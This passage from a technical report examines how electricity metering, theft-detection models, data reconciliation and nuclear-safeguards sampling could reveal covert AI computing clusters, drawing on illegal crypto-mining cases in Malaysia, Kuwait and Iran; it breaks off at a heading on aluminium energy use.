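| Source of error | Assumption | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Check meter | 0.5% of the load | 0.75 kW |
| Customers' meters, shared error | 0.3% of the load | 0.45 kW |
| Customers' meters, random error | 1% per meter | 0.15 kW |
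| Loss in the local wires | 4.5 kW, known to within 20% | 0.90 kW |
| Combined | | 1.3 kW |

The detectable diversion is about 4 kW, enough for three H100s. A utility with 50,000 such transformers would need a stricter threshold, because a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 2,500 false alarms each time it closed the balances. With the threshold at five standard errors, measurement error would cause about one false alarm in every 70 rounds, and the detectable diversion would rise to 8 kW, or six H100s. That is well below the 16 H100s at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start to require monitoring, so this method is sensitive enough to find a cluster that bypasses its meter in an ordinary street.

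Errors in the utility's records usually cause more trouble than errors in measurement. If a bakery draws 10 kW from one transformer but the database lists it under the neighbouring one, the first transformer's balance shows 10 kW missing and the second's shows 10 kW too much. Such pairs are easy to recognise, but the utility has to clear thousands of them before alarms are useful. It also needs a meter on every transformer and a working interval meter for every customer.

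Few utilities have gone that far. Malaysia's Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB) has piloted transformer meters. GSMA's *Partnering to minimise electricity theft and line losses in Pakistan* describes a cheaper arrangement at the Peshawar utility, which combines a monitoring unit on the transformer with a low-cost smart meter that serves several consumers.

### Models that flag unusual customers

Utilities without check meters look for theft in customers' billing histories. A statistical model gives every customer a score based on features such as a sudden fall in consumption, a large difference from similar neighbours or a warning from the meter. Inspectors visit the customers with the highest scores. MSEDCL's model, for example, continuously analyses more than 50 criteria, including past consumption, abrupt changes in demand and signs of interference with the meter.

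Most such models learn from examples, so they need data from customers already known to be thieves. The State Grid Corporation of China released the best-known set of real examples, which contains daily readings for about 42,000 customers over nearly three years, with about one in twelve labelled as a thief. Researchers often score their models by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen thief above a randomly chosen honest customer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Published AUCs for the State Grid data range from a little under 0.8 to above 0.95.

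Part of that spread comes from how researchers prepare the data. Because theft cases are scarce, some researchers create more by copying or blending real ones. If they do this before setting aside the test data, near-copies of the same case end up in both the training and test sets, which inflates the model's test score.

Other researchers simulate the thefts. They take readings from customers they assume are honest, often the 5,000 or so homes and businesses in an Irish smart-meter trial, and lower some of the readings with a formula. The model then has to recognise the formula. Real thieves have no reason to follow it, and honest customers' readings also fall when they go on holiday, lose tenants or install solar panels. A high score on simulated thefts is therefore weak evidence of how many thieves an inspector would find.

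These models also have trouble detecting hidden computers. If the computers in a rented shop have never drawn power through the meter, the shop's history contains no drop, and its low metered use looks like that of any other quiet shop. The only clue is a mismatch between that low use and something outside the billing data, such as fans running all night in a locked building.

### Why most flagged customers are honest

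Even a good model produces mostly false alarms when theft is rare. Suppose a model flags 90% of thieves and 5% of honest customers. The table shows the results for a million customers as the share of thieves falls.

| Share of thieves | Thieves flagged | Honest customers flagged | Honest share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 5% |
| 8.5% | 76,500 | 45,750 | 37% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 85% |
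| 0.034% | 306 | 49,983 | 99.4% |

The top row corresponds to an artificially balanced test set, and the second is close to the State Grid data. The last row uses a rate from the field. Bernama's *DTM And Smart Meters Help Uncover More Electricity Theft* (2026) reports that TNB's region had 5.56 million smart meters in 2025 and that the utility detected 1,900 cases of theft among their users that year, or about one per 2,900 meters. The true rate must be higher, since some thieves escape, but even at ten times the detected rate, about 94% of the flagged customers would be honest.

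Utilities reduce the problem by visiting only the customers at the top of the list. They can also rank customers by the amount of energy at stake, which puts a suspected mining site above a household. These steps would be less useful to an inspector looking for covert AI clusters. If ten such clusters were hidden among 100,000 industrial customers, the same model would flag nine of them along with about 5,000 ordinary factories, cold stores and hospitals. The model would also have no past cases to learn from.

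Comparing test results with real inspections requires knowing how many visits found nothing, which utilities seldom publish. MSEDCL announced that its model and 190 inspection squads had found 27,964 thefts in three months. That is 147 per squad, or about two per working day. If each squad visited ten premises a day, roughly one visit in five found theft, and at twenty a day it would be one in ten. These rates are plausible for a region with a lot of theft, but far below the 95% that a balanced test set would suggest. They also don't separate the model's contribution from that of inspectors who already knew which streets to visit.

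The thefts were mostly small. The total of 662.8 million rupees averages about 23,700 rupees per case. At an assumed 8 rupees per kilowatt-hour, that is about 3,000 kWh, roughly what a single H100 uses in three months.

### The Malaysian record

Malaysia has published more about illegal mining than most countries. Mining is legal there if the operator obtains power properly and pays taxes, so the offence is the theft. In July 2026 the deputy home minister, Shamsul Anuar Nasarah, told parliament that between 2022 and May 2026 the police campaign had led to 3,049 raids, 75,578 seized machines and 629 arrests. ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports these totals, and The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) attributes the rounded number of machines to the minister.

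A mining machine draws 2 to 3.5 kW, by an Iranian official's estimate. The average raid seized 25 machines, so a typical site drew between 50 and 87 kW, the same as 38 to 67 H100s. All the seized machines together would draw 150 to 265 MW, though they never all ran at once. Some sites were much smaller. The Star's *Cops seize 61 bitcoin machines, uncover electricity theft at nine locations* (2025) describes a July 2025 case in which police in the Manjung district found about seven machines per location, which would draw roughly as much power as 10 to 18 H100s. Inspectors on an ordinary grid can therefore find loads near the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, at least some of the time.

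The cost of the theft is less certain. News reports often put it at $1.1 billion, sometimes alongside the number of seized machines, but the two figures come from different offices and cover different years. The $1.1 billion comes from the energy ministry's written reply to the member of parliament Khoo Poay Tiong, which reported 4.57 billion ringgit of stolen power at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025, as summarised in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* (Eng, 2025).

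Other officials gave different totals. Daily Express' *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs TNB over RM400m* (2024) quotes a far lower one from the head of the federal police's criminal investigation department. The Star's *Power theft linked to crypto mining costs RM4.8bil in losses* (2025) gives the deputy energy minister's figure, and its *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025) reports an answer in parliament by the deputy prime minister, Fadillah Yusof. The last column below converts each total to a steady load, assuming a price of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour.

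| Official source | Period | Premises | Loss in ringgit | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2020 to October 2024 | not given | 441 million | 21 MW |
| Deputy energy minister | 2018 to June 2025 | not given | 4.8 billion | 146 MW |
| Energy ministry | 2020 to August 2025 | 13,827 | 4.57 billion | 184 MW |
| Deputy prime minister | 2020 to November 2025 | 14,489 | 5.14 billion | 199 MW |

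The three government totals are roughly consistent. The police total is about a tenth as large, even though it covers all electricity theft, not just mining. The police may have counted only cases that reached them. That would fit with Fadillah's statement that TNB opened 77 investigation papers for 14,489 premises. The government totals may also include TNB's estimates of how much electricity a site had used before anyone found it.

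The discrepancy matters because it changes how long a site seems to have run. The ministry's figures come to 330,000 ringgit per premises, or about 660,000 kWh at the assumed price. A site the size of the average raided one would need 10 to 18 months to use that much. cryptonewz's *Power Thefts from Illegal Crypto Mining Jumped 300% in 6 Years* reports that TNB detected 2,303 mining cases a year from 2020 to 2024. Dividing the police total among those cases gives only five to nine weeks per site. The smallest training run that the draft treaty would prohibit needs about 365 MWh, which a site of the same size would use in six to ten months. The average site therefore ran long enough to supply that energy according to the ministry's figures, but far too briefly according to the police figures. Neither estimate is firm, because police probably raided the larger sites and TNB's other cases may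 have involved fewer machines.

In one of the shorter cases, police in Johor arrested three men in July 2026 who had run 71 machines at four rented premises for about a month (The Straits Times, *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency*, 2026). The police did not disclose what led them there.

If the ministry is right, miners took a little over 1% of the electricity on a grid that carries about 15,000 MW on average. A jump of that size in one year would have been at least five standard deviations in the Texas series. But the theft in Malaysia grew gradually, with detected cases rising from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, so much of it would already have been in the baseline of any year-to-year comparison.

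### What led inspectors to the sites

None of the official totals divides the cases by the first clue, but other figures narrow the possibilities.

Public complaints started only a minority of cases, unless many of them exposed several sites each. TNB received 1,699 complaints about mining from 2020 to 2024, compared with about 11,500 detected cases, so complaints could account for at most 15% of cases if each exposed one site. One investigation can cover several sites, as in Manjung, where raids that followed complaints of electricity theft covered nine locations.

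Fadillah credited transformer meters and smart meters with the rise in detected theft among smart-meter users, from 379 cases in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025. But more theft or more smart meters would also have raised the count. The 5,133 cases over the five years cost TNB 41 million ringgit, less than 1% of the losses the ministry attributed to mining. That is about 8,000 ringgit per case, while the average mining site in the ministry's reply cost forty times as much. The meters may have caught miners very early, but more probably most of these cases were ordinary households and shops.

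TNB also watches for spikes in demand and keeps a database of suspect premises with their owners and tenants. The database makes sense because the operators move between rented buildings, often under somebody else's name. Fadillah mentioned 85 cases in which operators had misused a person's identity or data.

The final search relies heavily on heat and noise. Investigators use drones and handheld thermal devices to find buildings that are hotter than their declared use would explain, and police carry sensors that detect irregular power use. *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid* (Weeks, Chan and Ismail) describes residents who complained of strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the sound of their machines. Some miners also shield their buildings against thermal cameras. It is unknown how often such concealment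 works, because undetected miners don't appear in the statistics.

In November 2026, police in the state of Perak seized another 48 machines, according to Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*.

### Kuwait: a district whose load fell by more than half

In Kuwait's best-known case, the meters had recorded the power used. In April 2025 the electricity ministry noticed an unusual rise in consumption and sent inspectors to Al-Wafrah, a residential area in the far south, where they identified about 100 homes. *100 Homes in Al-Wafra Caught Using Power for Crypto Mining* (Arab Times, 2025) reports that some had used more than 100,000 kWh in March, about 20 times as much as their neighbours, and that their consumption hardly varied between day and night. The communications regulator helped by tracing internet addresses linked to mining.

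A home that uses 100,000 kWh in a month draws 134 kW on average, enough for about 100 H100s, and that is high enough to notice without a theft model. The ministry found these homes by comparing their usage with that of other homes, which would have been much less effective if the miners had rented factories. A transformer balance would have shown nothing wrong, because the homes' meters worked.

After the raids, the load on the area's main transformer stations fell 58%, from 85 to 36 MW, despite warmer weather, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025). GDN Online gives the ministry's figure as 55%. Either drop is far too large to be measurement error.

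The homes identified do not fully explain the drop in load. One hundred homes at 134 kW each would draw about 13 MW, but the load fell by 49 MW. To account for the whole drop, the average mining home would have had to draw nearly 500 kW. More likely, other miners switched off when the raids began, or the inspectors found more sites later. If so, the first inspection had identified the source of only about a quarter of the lost load. The district's supply meters gave a better estimate of the total than the inspectors did, but only after the load had fallen and the earlier readings could be compared with the later ones.

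### Iran: a national load during an internet outage

Iran's national electricity consumption fell by 2,400 MW during an internet outage linked to the 2025 conflict with Israel. The state power company, Tavanir, attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal mining machines that had stopped working, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025). Mining machines need a connection to the cryptocurrency network, so a nationwide outage would switch off nearly all of them within minutes and leave most other loads running, which separates mining from other demand much better than a raid does.

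But the fall in load took place during a war, when offices and factories close and people leave the cities, which also lowers demand. The 2,400 MW works out at 2.7 kW per machine, in the middle of the usual range, but this does not confirm the figure if Tavanir obtained the number of machines by dividing the fall in load by a typical wattage, as it may have done. A Tavanir deputy director, Mohammad Allahdad, separately put mining at nearly 2,000 MW, or about 5% of national consumption. The published figures do not show whether mining accounted for most of the fall or much less.

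Even half of that load, 1,200 MW, could run more than 900,000 H100s. Iran had not found and disconnected it, although Tavanir knew that illegal mining was widespread and had strong reason to stop it during a severe power shortage. Authorities had seized over 250,000 machines in six provinces. If Tavanir's estimate of those still running is correct, they had found roughly a quarter of the illegal machines.

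Investigators in Iran use clues similar to those in Malaysia but rely more on informants. Tavanir pays up to 200 million tomans, about $2,300, for a report of an illegal site. In the southern city of Ahvaz, 108 machines in an abandoned factory caused voltage drops that led neighbours to complain. Investigators also treat surveillance cameras on an apparently empty building as a warning sign. Allahdad said that illegal sites were hardest to identify in large industrial areas, where a load of a few hundred kilowatts is not unusual.

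In June 2026, Iranian officials were still offering rewards and warning about the burden on the grid, according to *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026). In December, with Iran short of electricity, members of parliament amended the law to make mining without a permit illegal, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей*, 2026).

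### Sites nobody found, and operators who would pay

The seizure figures count only the sites that were found, so Malaysia's rising total could reflect better detection or more mining. To estimate the share of mining that goes undetected, a utility would have to inspect premises chosen at random, or measure a district's load before and after all the miners stopped. The data from Al-Wafrah and the Iranian outage approximate the second method, and in both cases the load that disappeared was about four times what inspectors had identified. Both ratios rest on doubtful numbers, so their agreement may be a coincidence.

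Miners also have a stronger reason to steal electricity than the people an AI inspectorate would be looking for. Electricity is a miner's largest running cost, so miners go where power is subsidised or steal it. An H100 cost roughly $30,000 new and uses about 11,400 kWh a year, worth some $1,100 at 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Stealing that power would save its owner less than 4% of the purchase price each year and risk attracting the utility's attention. An owner who cared about secrecy would pay the bill, leaving inspectors with the Kuwaiti method of comparing a customer with its neighbours. The owner could get around this by locating near customers that use just as much power.

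In some respects, miners are harder to catch than operators of AI training clusters. Mining machines work independently and need little internet bandwidth, so an operator can spread them across hundreds of shops and accept losing some to the police. Most AI training needs fast links between chips, which is a reason to keep them together, and the chips are too expensive to abandon. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws 6.5 MW, 75 to 130 times as much as the average Malaysian mining site. A load that large could not be hidden behind a street transformer, but it could be mistaken for a factory, and it might keep running if the country's internet went down.

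## Using redundant meters to find a wrong or falsified reading

A check meter can show that energy is missing behind a transformer, but the cause may be a faulty meter rather than theft. Further measurements can sometimes distinguish the two before a crew visits. Because energy is conserved, accurate readings must satisfy the balance equations. When engineers have more readings than the minimum they need, they can check them against each other, and the pattern of any mismatch often indicates the fault.

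### Why a spare reading is useful

If one main cable in a switch room feeds three branches, A, B and C, and losses are negligible, then main = A + B + C. Engineers can calculate the flow in any one of these cables from meter readings on the other three. A fourth meter is therefore redundant, and its reading can be compared with the calculated flow. If branch C had no meter, engineers could still calculate its flow, but they would have no reading to compare it with.

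As long as the meters determine every flow, the number of independent checks is the number of balance equations minus the number of unmetered flows. For larger networks, *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) describes a procedure for merging balance areas joined by an unmetered line until every remaining line has a meter. If an operator removes the meter between two buildings, an inspector therefore has one balance to check instead of two.

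### Data reconciliation

Suppose the main meter reads 100.0 MW with a standard error of 0.3 MW, and the branch meters read 40.2, 35.1 and 22.9 MW with standard errors of 0.2 MW each. The branches add up to 98.2 MW, so 1.8 MW is missing, enough to run about 1,400 H100s. The standard error of the gap is √(0.3² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.46 MW. The gap is 3.9 standard errors, and measurement error alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 12,000 balances.

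Data reconciliation adjusts redundant readings by the least amount that makes them obey conservation of energy. It comes from chemical engineering, where plants have hundreds of instruments on connected pipes. Özyurt and Pike (2004), in *Theory and practice of simultaneous data reconciliation and gross error detection*, trace the first solution to a 1961 paper by Kuehn and Davidson on the computer control of plants. The usual method is weighted least squares. It finds the adjusted flows xᵢ that minimize

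the sum of (yᵢ − xᵢ)²/sigmaᵢ², subject to Bx = 0,

where yᵢ are the readings and each row of the matrix B is one balance equation. For the switch room, B is the single row (1, −1, −1, −1). If V is the matrix of the meters' error variances, the solution is

x = y − VBᵀ(BVBᵀ)⁻¹By.

The formula, read from right to left, starts with By, which lists the gap in each balance. BVBᵀ contains the variances of those gaps, and multiplying by its inverse gives the more precise balances more weight. VBᵀ then distributes the corrections among the meters. With only one balance, each meter's correction is a share of the gap proportional to the square of its standard error.

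| Meter | Reading | Standard error | Share of the gap | Adjusted flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 100.0 MW | 0.3 MW | 43% | 99.23 MW |
| Branch A | 40.2 MW | 0.2 MW | 19% | 40.54 MW |
| Branch B | 35.1 MW | 0.2 MW | 19% | 35.44 MW |
| Branch C | 22.9 MW | 0.2 MW | 19% | 23.24 MW |

If all the errors are ordinary noise, reconciliation improves the figures. The standard error of the main flow, for example, falls from 0.30 to 0.23 MW. Errors that several meters share appear in V as covariances. If the three branch meters also shared an error of 0.3%, the same gap would be only 3.3 sigma.

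Reconciliation gives much worse results when one reading contains a gross error, an error too large to be ordinary noise. Suppose the meter on branch A reads 1.8 MW low and the other three are exactly right. Reconciliation then corrects branch A by only 0.34 MW and moves the other three flows away from their true values. The adjusted accounts balance, but all four figures are wrong, which engineers call smearing. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) gives smearing as the reason to find and remove gross errors before relying on the reconciled values. An inspector should therefore ask for the raw readings, because an operator who supplies only reconciled figures has already spread any missing power across the meters.

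### Five explanations for one gap

The global test checks whether the readings as a whole are consistent. It compares the minimized sum of squares, here 1.8²/0.21 = 15.4, with the chi-squared distribution, which describes how large such sums become by chance. For one balance and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 3.84, so the switch room's readings clearly fail the test.

To look for the faulty meter, engineers can use the measurement test, which divides each meter's adjustment by the standard error of that adjustment. In the switch room, the result is 3.9 for all four meters. The main meter has the largest adjustment, but it also has the largest standard error. Tamhane and Mah prove that the results are always equal when a single balance links the meters, whatever their accuracy. Engineers therefore cannot tell from this test whether the main meter reads 1.8 MW high, one of the three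 branch meters reads 1.8 MW low, or an unmetered fourth branch draws 1.8 MW.

An inspector is looking for a real loss between meters, which is easy to overlook. Bagajewicz's *Data Reconciliation and Instrumentation Upgrade. Overview and Challenges* gives the example of a pipe with a flow of 100 at one end, 95 at the other and a leak of 5 in between. A standard search method attributes the difference to the upstream meter. Commercial programs in the early 2000s considered only faulty meters and discarded the suspect reading. Such software would treat the power drawn by a hidden computing cluster as a meter error and balance the accounts without it.

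Even with more meters, engineers cannot always tell which ones are wrong. In another of Bagajewicz's examples, a network has six meters, and the errors could lie in any two of three particular meters. One pair could have one meter reading 2 too low and the other 1 too high, but different errors in either of the other pairs would fit the balances exactly as well. Engineers can list such equivalent explanations in advance from the network's layout, because they occur where the suspect lines and leaks form a closed loop. An inspector could use this list to decide where to install another meter.

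Additional equations can help as much as additional meters. Tamhane and Mah work through a chemical unit with four metered streams. The imbalance in total flow is only 0.6 sigma, so that balance alone shows no problem. But each stream contains three substances in known proportions, which allows a separate balance for each substance. Used together, the three balances identify two of the four meters as suspect, with test values of 2.7 and 2.6 against a threshold of 2.5. Testing each balance by itself would have missed the errors, because they nearly cancelled in every one.

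Physical limits can also rule out an explanation for inconsistent readings. In Tamhane and Mah's example of an ammonia plant, two hydrogen readings were equally suspect, and discarding either one made the remaining data consistent. But discarding one of them implied negative hydrogen flows in five pipes, so the other reading was probably the wrong one. Electrical engineers can likewise reject an explanation that requires a cable to carry more than its rating.

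### What a second meter on one branch reveals

Suppose the engineers install a second, equally accurate meter next to the old one on branch C. The readings must now satisfy two equations, one requiring the flows to balance and the other requiring the two readings on branch C to agree.

To include an unmetered branch among the suspects, the engineer needs a test that covers leaks as well as meter errors. Narasimhan and Mah (1987), in *Generalized likelihood ratio method for gross error identification*, introduced a test that detects a gross error, identifies it and estimates its size. For each suspect, the engineer works out the gaps that a 1 MW error there would cause. If the old meter on branch C read 1 MW low, 1 MW would be missing from the main balance and the old meter would read 1 MW below the new one. An unmetered branch drawing 1 MW would also leave 1 MW missing from the main balance,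 but the two meters on branch C would agree. The engineer then finds the size of error that best fits the observed gaps and calculates how far the sum of squares falls after allowing for that error. The suspect that gives the largest fall is the most likely source of the gaps.

The square root of this fall equals the meter's value in the measurement test. The table shows that value for two possible readings of the new meter. The threshold is about 2.4 for a false-alarm rate of 5% across the whole set.

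| Suspect | New meter reads 24.6 MW | New meter reads 23.0 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Old meter on branch C | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| New meter on branch C | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Main meter | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Meter on branch A or B | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Unmetered branch | 2.2 | 4.0 |

A reading of 24.6 MW identifies the old meter on branch C as faulty. If we assume it reads 1.7 MW low, the sum of squares falls from 40.9 to 0.05, and no power is missing from the switch room. The new meter is accurate but also exceeds the threshold, because the calculation spreads the old meter's error to it. Engineers who discarded every reading above the threshold would lose both meters on branch C. They usually remove the worst reading, repeat the calculation and check for other suspicious readings.

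A reading of 23.0 MW rules out the old meter as the cause, but the other four explanations still fit the readings equally well, with a best estimate of 1.75 MW for the error. Ruling out the main meter and the meters on branches A and B would require a second meter alongside each. If every pair then agreed and 1.8 MW were still missing, the gap would be 5.6 sigma. The only single explanations left would be an unmetered branch or an error shared by both meters in a pair, such as one from a common voltage transformer.

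Doubling all the meters would lower the smallest detectable diversion only from 1.5 to 1.07 MW, or from about 1,160 to 820 H100s. The larger benefit is that inspectors would know whether to look for a faulty instrument or an undeclared cable.

### State estimation on power grids

Grid operators make a similar calculation every few minutes. Fred Schweppe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed it around 1970 as state estimation, and *Measurement Data Analysis* (Almasy, 1994) treats it and data reconciliation as one problem. The "state" is the voltage at every substation and its timing relative to the other substations. These voltages and the properties of the lines, such as resistance, determine every flow, so the program uses weighted least squares to find the voltages that best fit all the measurements. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, now takes its transmission losses from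 such a program.

Voltage readings provide extra equations, as composition measurements do in a chemical plant. *Gas Pipeline Leak Detection Using Rigorous Hydraulics and Global Optimization* (Ozturk, Kim and Bagajewicz, 2012) adds pressure readings to the generalized likelihood ratio test for the same reason. How much the extra readings help depends on their accuracy. Suppose branch A is a 33,000-volt cable with a resistance of 0.5 ohms in each of its three wires. An additional 1.8 MW would lower the voltage at the far end by about 16 volts per wire, or 0.08%. Two voltage transformers of accuracy class 0.2, one at each end, have a combined standard error of about 0.16%, twice the size of the drop. Voltage readings can therefore expose a badly wrong meter, but not a diversion of this size on a short cable.

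To find bad data, state estimation programs typically apply the global test and then remove the reading with the largest standardized error. On a large grid, testing each reading individually is much more sensitive to a single bad reading than the global test. A grid with 1,000 substations has 1,999 unknowns, so 4,000 measurements leave 2,001 checks. If one meter has an error that shifts its own test value by 6 sigma, the global test has only a 14% chance of raising an alarm, because it also includes the random error from all 2,001 checks. Individual tests would detect the error about 95% of the time, with a threshold strict enough to account for running 4,000 of them.

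More basically, state estimation calculates how much power each substation delivers but has no independent figure for how much the customers there should use. A hidden cluster adds to the demand at its substation, and if the substation's meters work, all the readings are consistent with each other. To find the cluster, the inspector still has to compare the substation's output with the customers' meters.

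### Results from working plants

Özyurt and Pike tested eight reconciliation methods on a sulfuric acid plant in Convent, Louisiana. The plant had 43 instruments, of which 14 would have been enough to determine its state. In data from one period of steady operation in June 1997, the methods flagged between 3 and 16 instruments, depending on the method and the threshold. In a second period they flagged between 8 and 16. The methods that had worked best in simulations flagged 9 to 13 instruments in the first period and 12 to 13 in the second.

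Some of these errors had identifiable causes. Three temperature readings came from faulty instruments. Four flow readings failed together because the plant had calibrated all four meters from the same two quantities, a compressor's outlet pressure and a turbine's speed. The meters therefore did not provide four independent checks.

Real data cannot show how many faults a method misses, so Özyurt and Pike also simulated the plant with known errors, about six or seven per trial. Ordinary least squares found 88% of them but also flagged an average of 6.7 sound instruments per trial. A method that gives less weight to large errors found 85% and flagged only 2.6 sound instruments. They obtained a similar result for a simulated steam network with 28 meters, a test case from *Gross error detection and data reconciliation in steam‐metering systems* (Serth and Heenan, 1986). With a quarter of the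 meters faulty, ordinary least squares found 76% of the faults and flagged 7.6 sound meters per trial, while the most conservative method found 68% and flagged 1.4.

Two other cases include some outside confirmation. At a refinery unit with 122 instruments, the methods flagged between 19 and 44 of them in one period. The plant's engineer examined the flagged readings and found them near or beyond the limits of what was possible. *Data reconciliation*, an industrial case study of a reactor that breaks down hydrocarbons with heat, reports that a separate analysis of the measurements agreed on the source and size of the errors.

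Redundancy can therefore find faulty instruments in real plants, but it wrongly flags enough good ones that someone has to check each result. It seems common for a tenth or more of the instruments in a working plant to fail such tests, so an inspector who treated every inconsistent meter as evidence of diversion would soon lose credibility. None of the operators of these plants was trying to deceive anyone, either. The tests assume that errors are unintentional, and a dishonest operator would choose false readings that satisfy the balance equations.

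### Comparing the operator's readings with the inspector's

On the one-gigawatt campus, the energy balance has a standard error of 5 MW. If an operator diverted 13 MW to run 10,000 hidden H100s and kept truthful records, the diversion would trigger an alarm 83% of the time. But the operator could hide the diversion by adding 13 MW of fictitious consumption to the records of the declared buildings. Unaccounted-for energy would then average zero, and the chance of an alarm would fall to the false-alarm rate of 5%.

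Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. They independently measure a random sample of the items in the operator's records and compare the results. The IAEA calls the discrepancy for a single item the operator–inspector difference. It projects the differences in the sample onto the whole inventory and calls the total the D statistic. When someone hides a loss behind false records instead of behind measurement error, the agency calls it "diversion into D".

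The agency also subtracts the D statistic from the operator's MUF to get the inspector's own estimate of MUF. This guards against an operator who leaves part of a diversion unexplained and hides the rest with false readings. If the campus operator split 13 MW evenly between the two methods, the ordinary balance would raise an alarm only 37% of the time. The inspector's balance would include all 13 MW because it is calculated from independent measurements.

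Some entries in the accounts are especially useful for this kind of concealment. The IAEA calls items such as waste and measured discards "MUF tuners", which an operator can use to bring MUF to a desired value if nobody verifies them. In an electricity balance, the counterparts are the loss factors and battery levels described earlier, which an inspector should verify along with the meters.

### How many meters to check

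An inspector who cannot measure everything needs to know how large a sample to take. The IAEA's formula is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/m)), rounded up,

where N is the number of items, m is the number the operator must falsify to hide the amount of interest, and β is the accepted chance that the sample contains none of them. To find m, the inspector divides the amount of interest by the amount hidden in each item and rounds up.

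Suppose the campus has 1,000 branch circuits that each carry about 1 MW according to the operator's records. To hide 13 MW, the operator could invent the entire load of 13 circuits or overstate the load of more circuits by smaller amounts. The table shows how many circuits the inspector must check to have a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of including a falsified one in the sample, the three levels the IAEA commonly uses.

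| Overstatement per circuit | Falsified circuits | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 13 | 18 | 52 | 163 |
| 0.25 MW | 52 | 5 | 14 | 44 |
| 0.05 MW | 260 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Small falsifications are more likely to appear in the sample, because it takes more of them to hide the same amount of power, but they are harder to recognise. The IAEA therefore divides the sample between quick checks for items that are missing altogether and more precise measurements for items that are only slightly wrong. Electricity meters are accurate enough for the precise measurements to work well. If the operator's meter and the inspector's each have a standard error of 0.25%, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.35%, and an overstatement of 5% is 14 times that. Even if the operator spread the 13 MW evenly over all 1,000 circuits, the average difference on nine of them would be more than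 5 standard errors, assuming a shared calibration error of 0.2%.

A sample is much better at showing that the records are false than at measuring the diversion. With 13 fictitious loads among 1,000 circuits, a sample of 163 would contain two on average, and the projected total would be about 13 MW with a standard error of 8 MW. But finding a single circuit with no load would justify checking all the others.

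The comparison with nuclear material fails in one respect, because an electrical load can change within seconds, whereas a sealed can of plutonium holds practically the same amount before, during and after a visit. A spot reading therefore proves little about the rest of the month. Inspectors would need to leave their own recorders on randomly chosen circuits for days or weeks and compare the recorded energy with the operator's figures for the same period.

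### The price of not trusting the operator

Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981), in *The Role of Materials Accounting in Integrated Safeguards Systems for Reprocessing Plants*, calculated how much sensitivity inspectors lose when the operator may be falsifying data. They used the design of a large plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, and assumed that the operator falsified data in the way hardest to detect. The table gives the probability of detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium over seven days, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

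| Part of the plant | Inspector's own or verified data | Unverified operator data, tested for falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical separation | 97% | 94% |
| Chopping and dissolving fuel | 64% | 56% |
| Storage of up to 9.9 tonnes of plutonium | 26% | 21% |

The loss is modest in every row, and the amount of material matters far more. Limiting the store to one tonne would raise its detection probability with verified data from 26% to 99%. All these figures assume that the inspector can either measure about as accurately as the operator or verify the operator's measurements. Hakkila and colleagues state that the probabilities are otherwise lower. An inspectorate auditing meters accurate to 0.2% with cheap clamp-on sensors would not achieve comparable results.

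Their analysis also explains why inspectors should examine neighbouring balance areas together. An operator who overstates one area's output also overstates the next area's input, so material appears to be missing from the next area. To make that area balance, the operator has to falsify its records too, and so on until the false entries reach a quantity that nobody else measures. At a reprocessing plant this might be waste. On a computing campus it is the final consumption in each building, unless somebody also measures the heat that leaves it.

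### Measurements outside the operator's control

A party that controls enough of the meters can report figures that balance, whatever the true flows are. Adding more meters under the same control does not prevent this, and neither does a better statistical test, because every test described above detects readings that are inconsistent with the others. Some of the measurements must therefore be outside the control of the party under inspection.

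The most valuable redundant meters are the supply meters at the boundary, because they measure the total that the operator has to account for. If the suspect is a private data centre, the grid company may be independent enough to provide them. The inspectorate would need its own instruments at the boundary if the suspect is a government that also controls the utility. Inspectors would also need to choose for themselves which internal circuits to check, and give the operator too little notice to prepare them.

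Independence has to cover the whole measuring chain. For the Barnwell design, Hakkila and colleagues wanted inspectors to have their own readout on the tanks' pressure sensors, to watch the calibrations and to submit samples that the operator's laboratory could not recognise. The IAEA also uses authentication to assure inspectors that data are genuine and come from a particular instrument. A digital signature protects a reading only after the meter has produced it, so inspectors would also have to test and seal the current and voltage transformers that feed the meter.

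## Power that is metered but misdescribed, or never metered

Instruments outside the operator's control can establish how much energy a site used, but not what it used the energy for. If 10,000 H100s start up in the industrial district as a "foundry" that pays its bills, their draw D raises the input and the measured use equally, so the supply balance does not change. The extra loss l in the wires cancels too, provided that the loss estimate is good:

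unaccounted-for energy = (input + D + l) − (measured use + D) − (loss + l) − change in storage.

More accurate meters would therefore not help. To find the cluster, inspectors have to compare the foundry's energy with what it has made.

### Energy per tonne of aluminium

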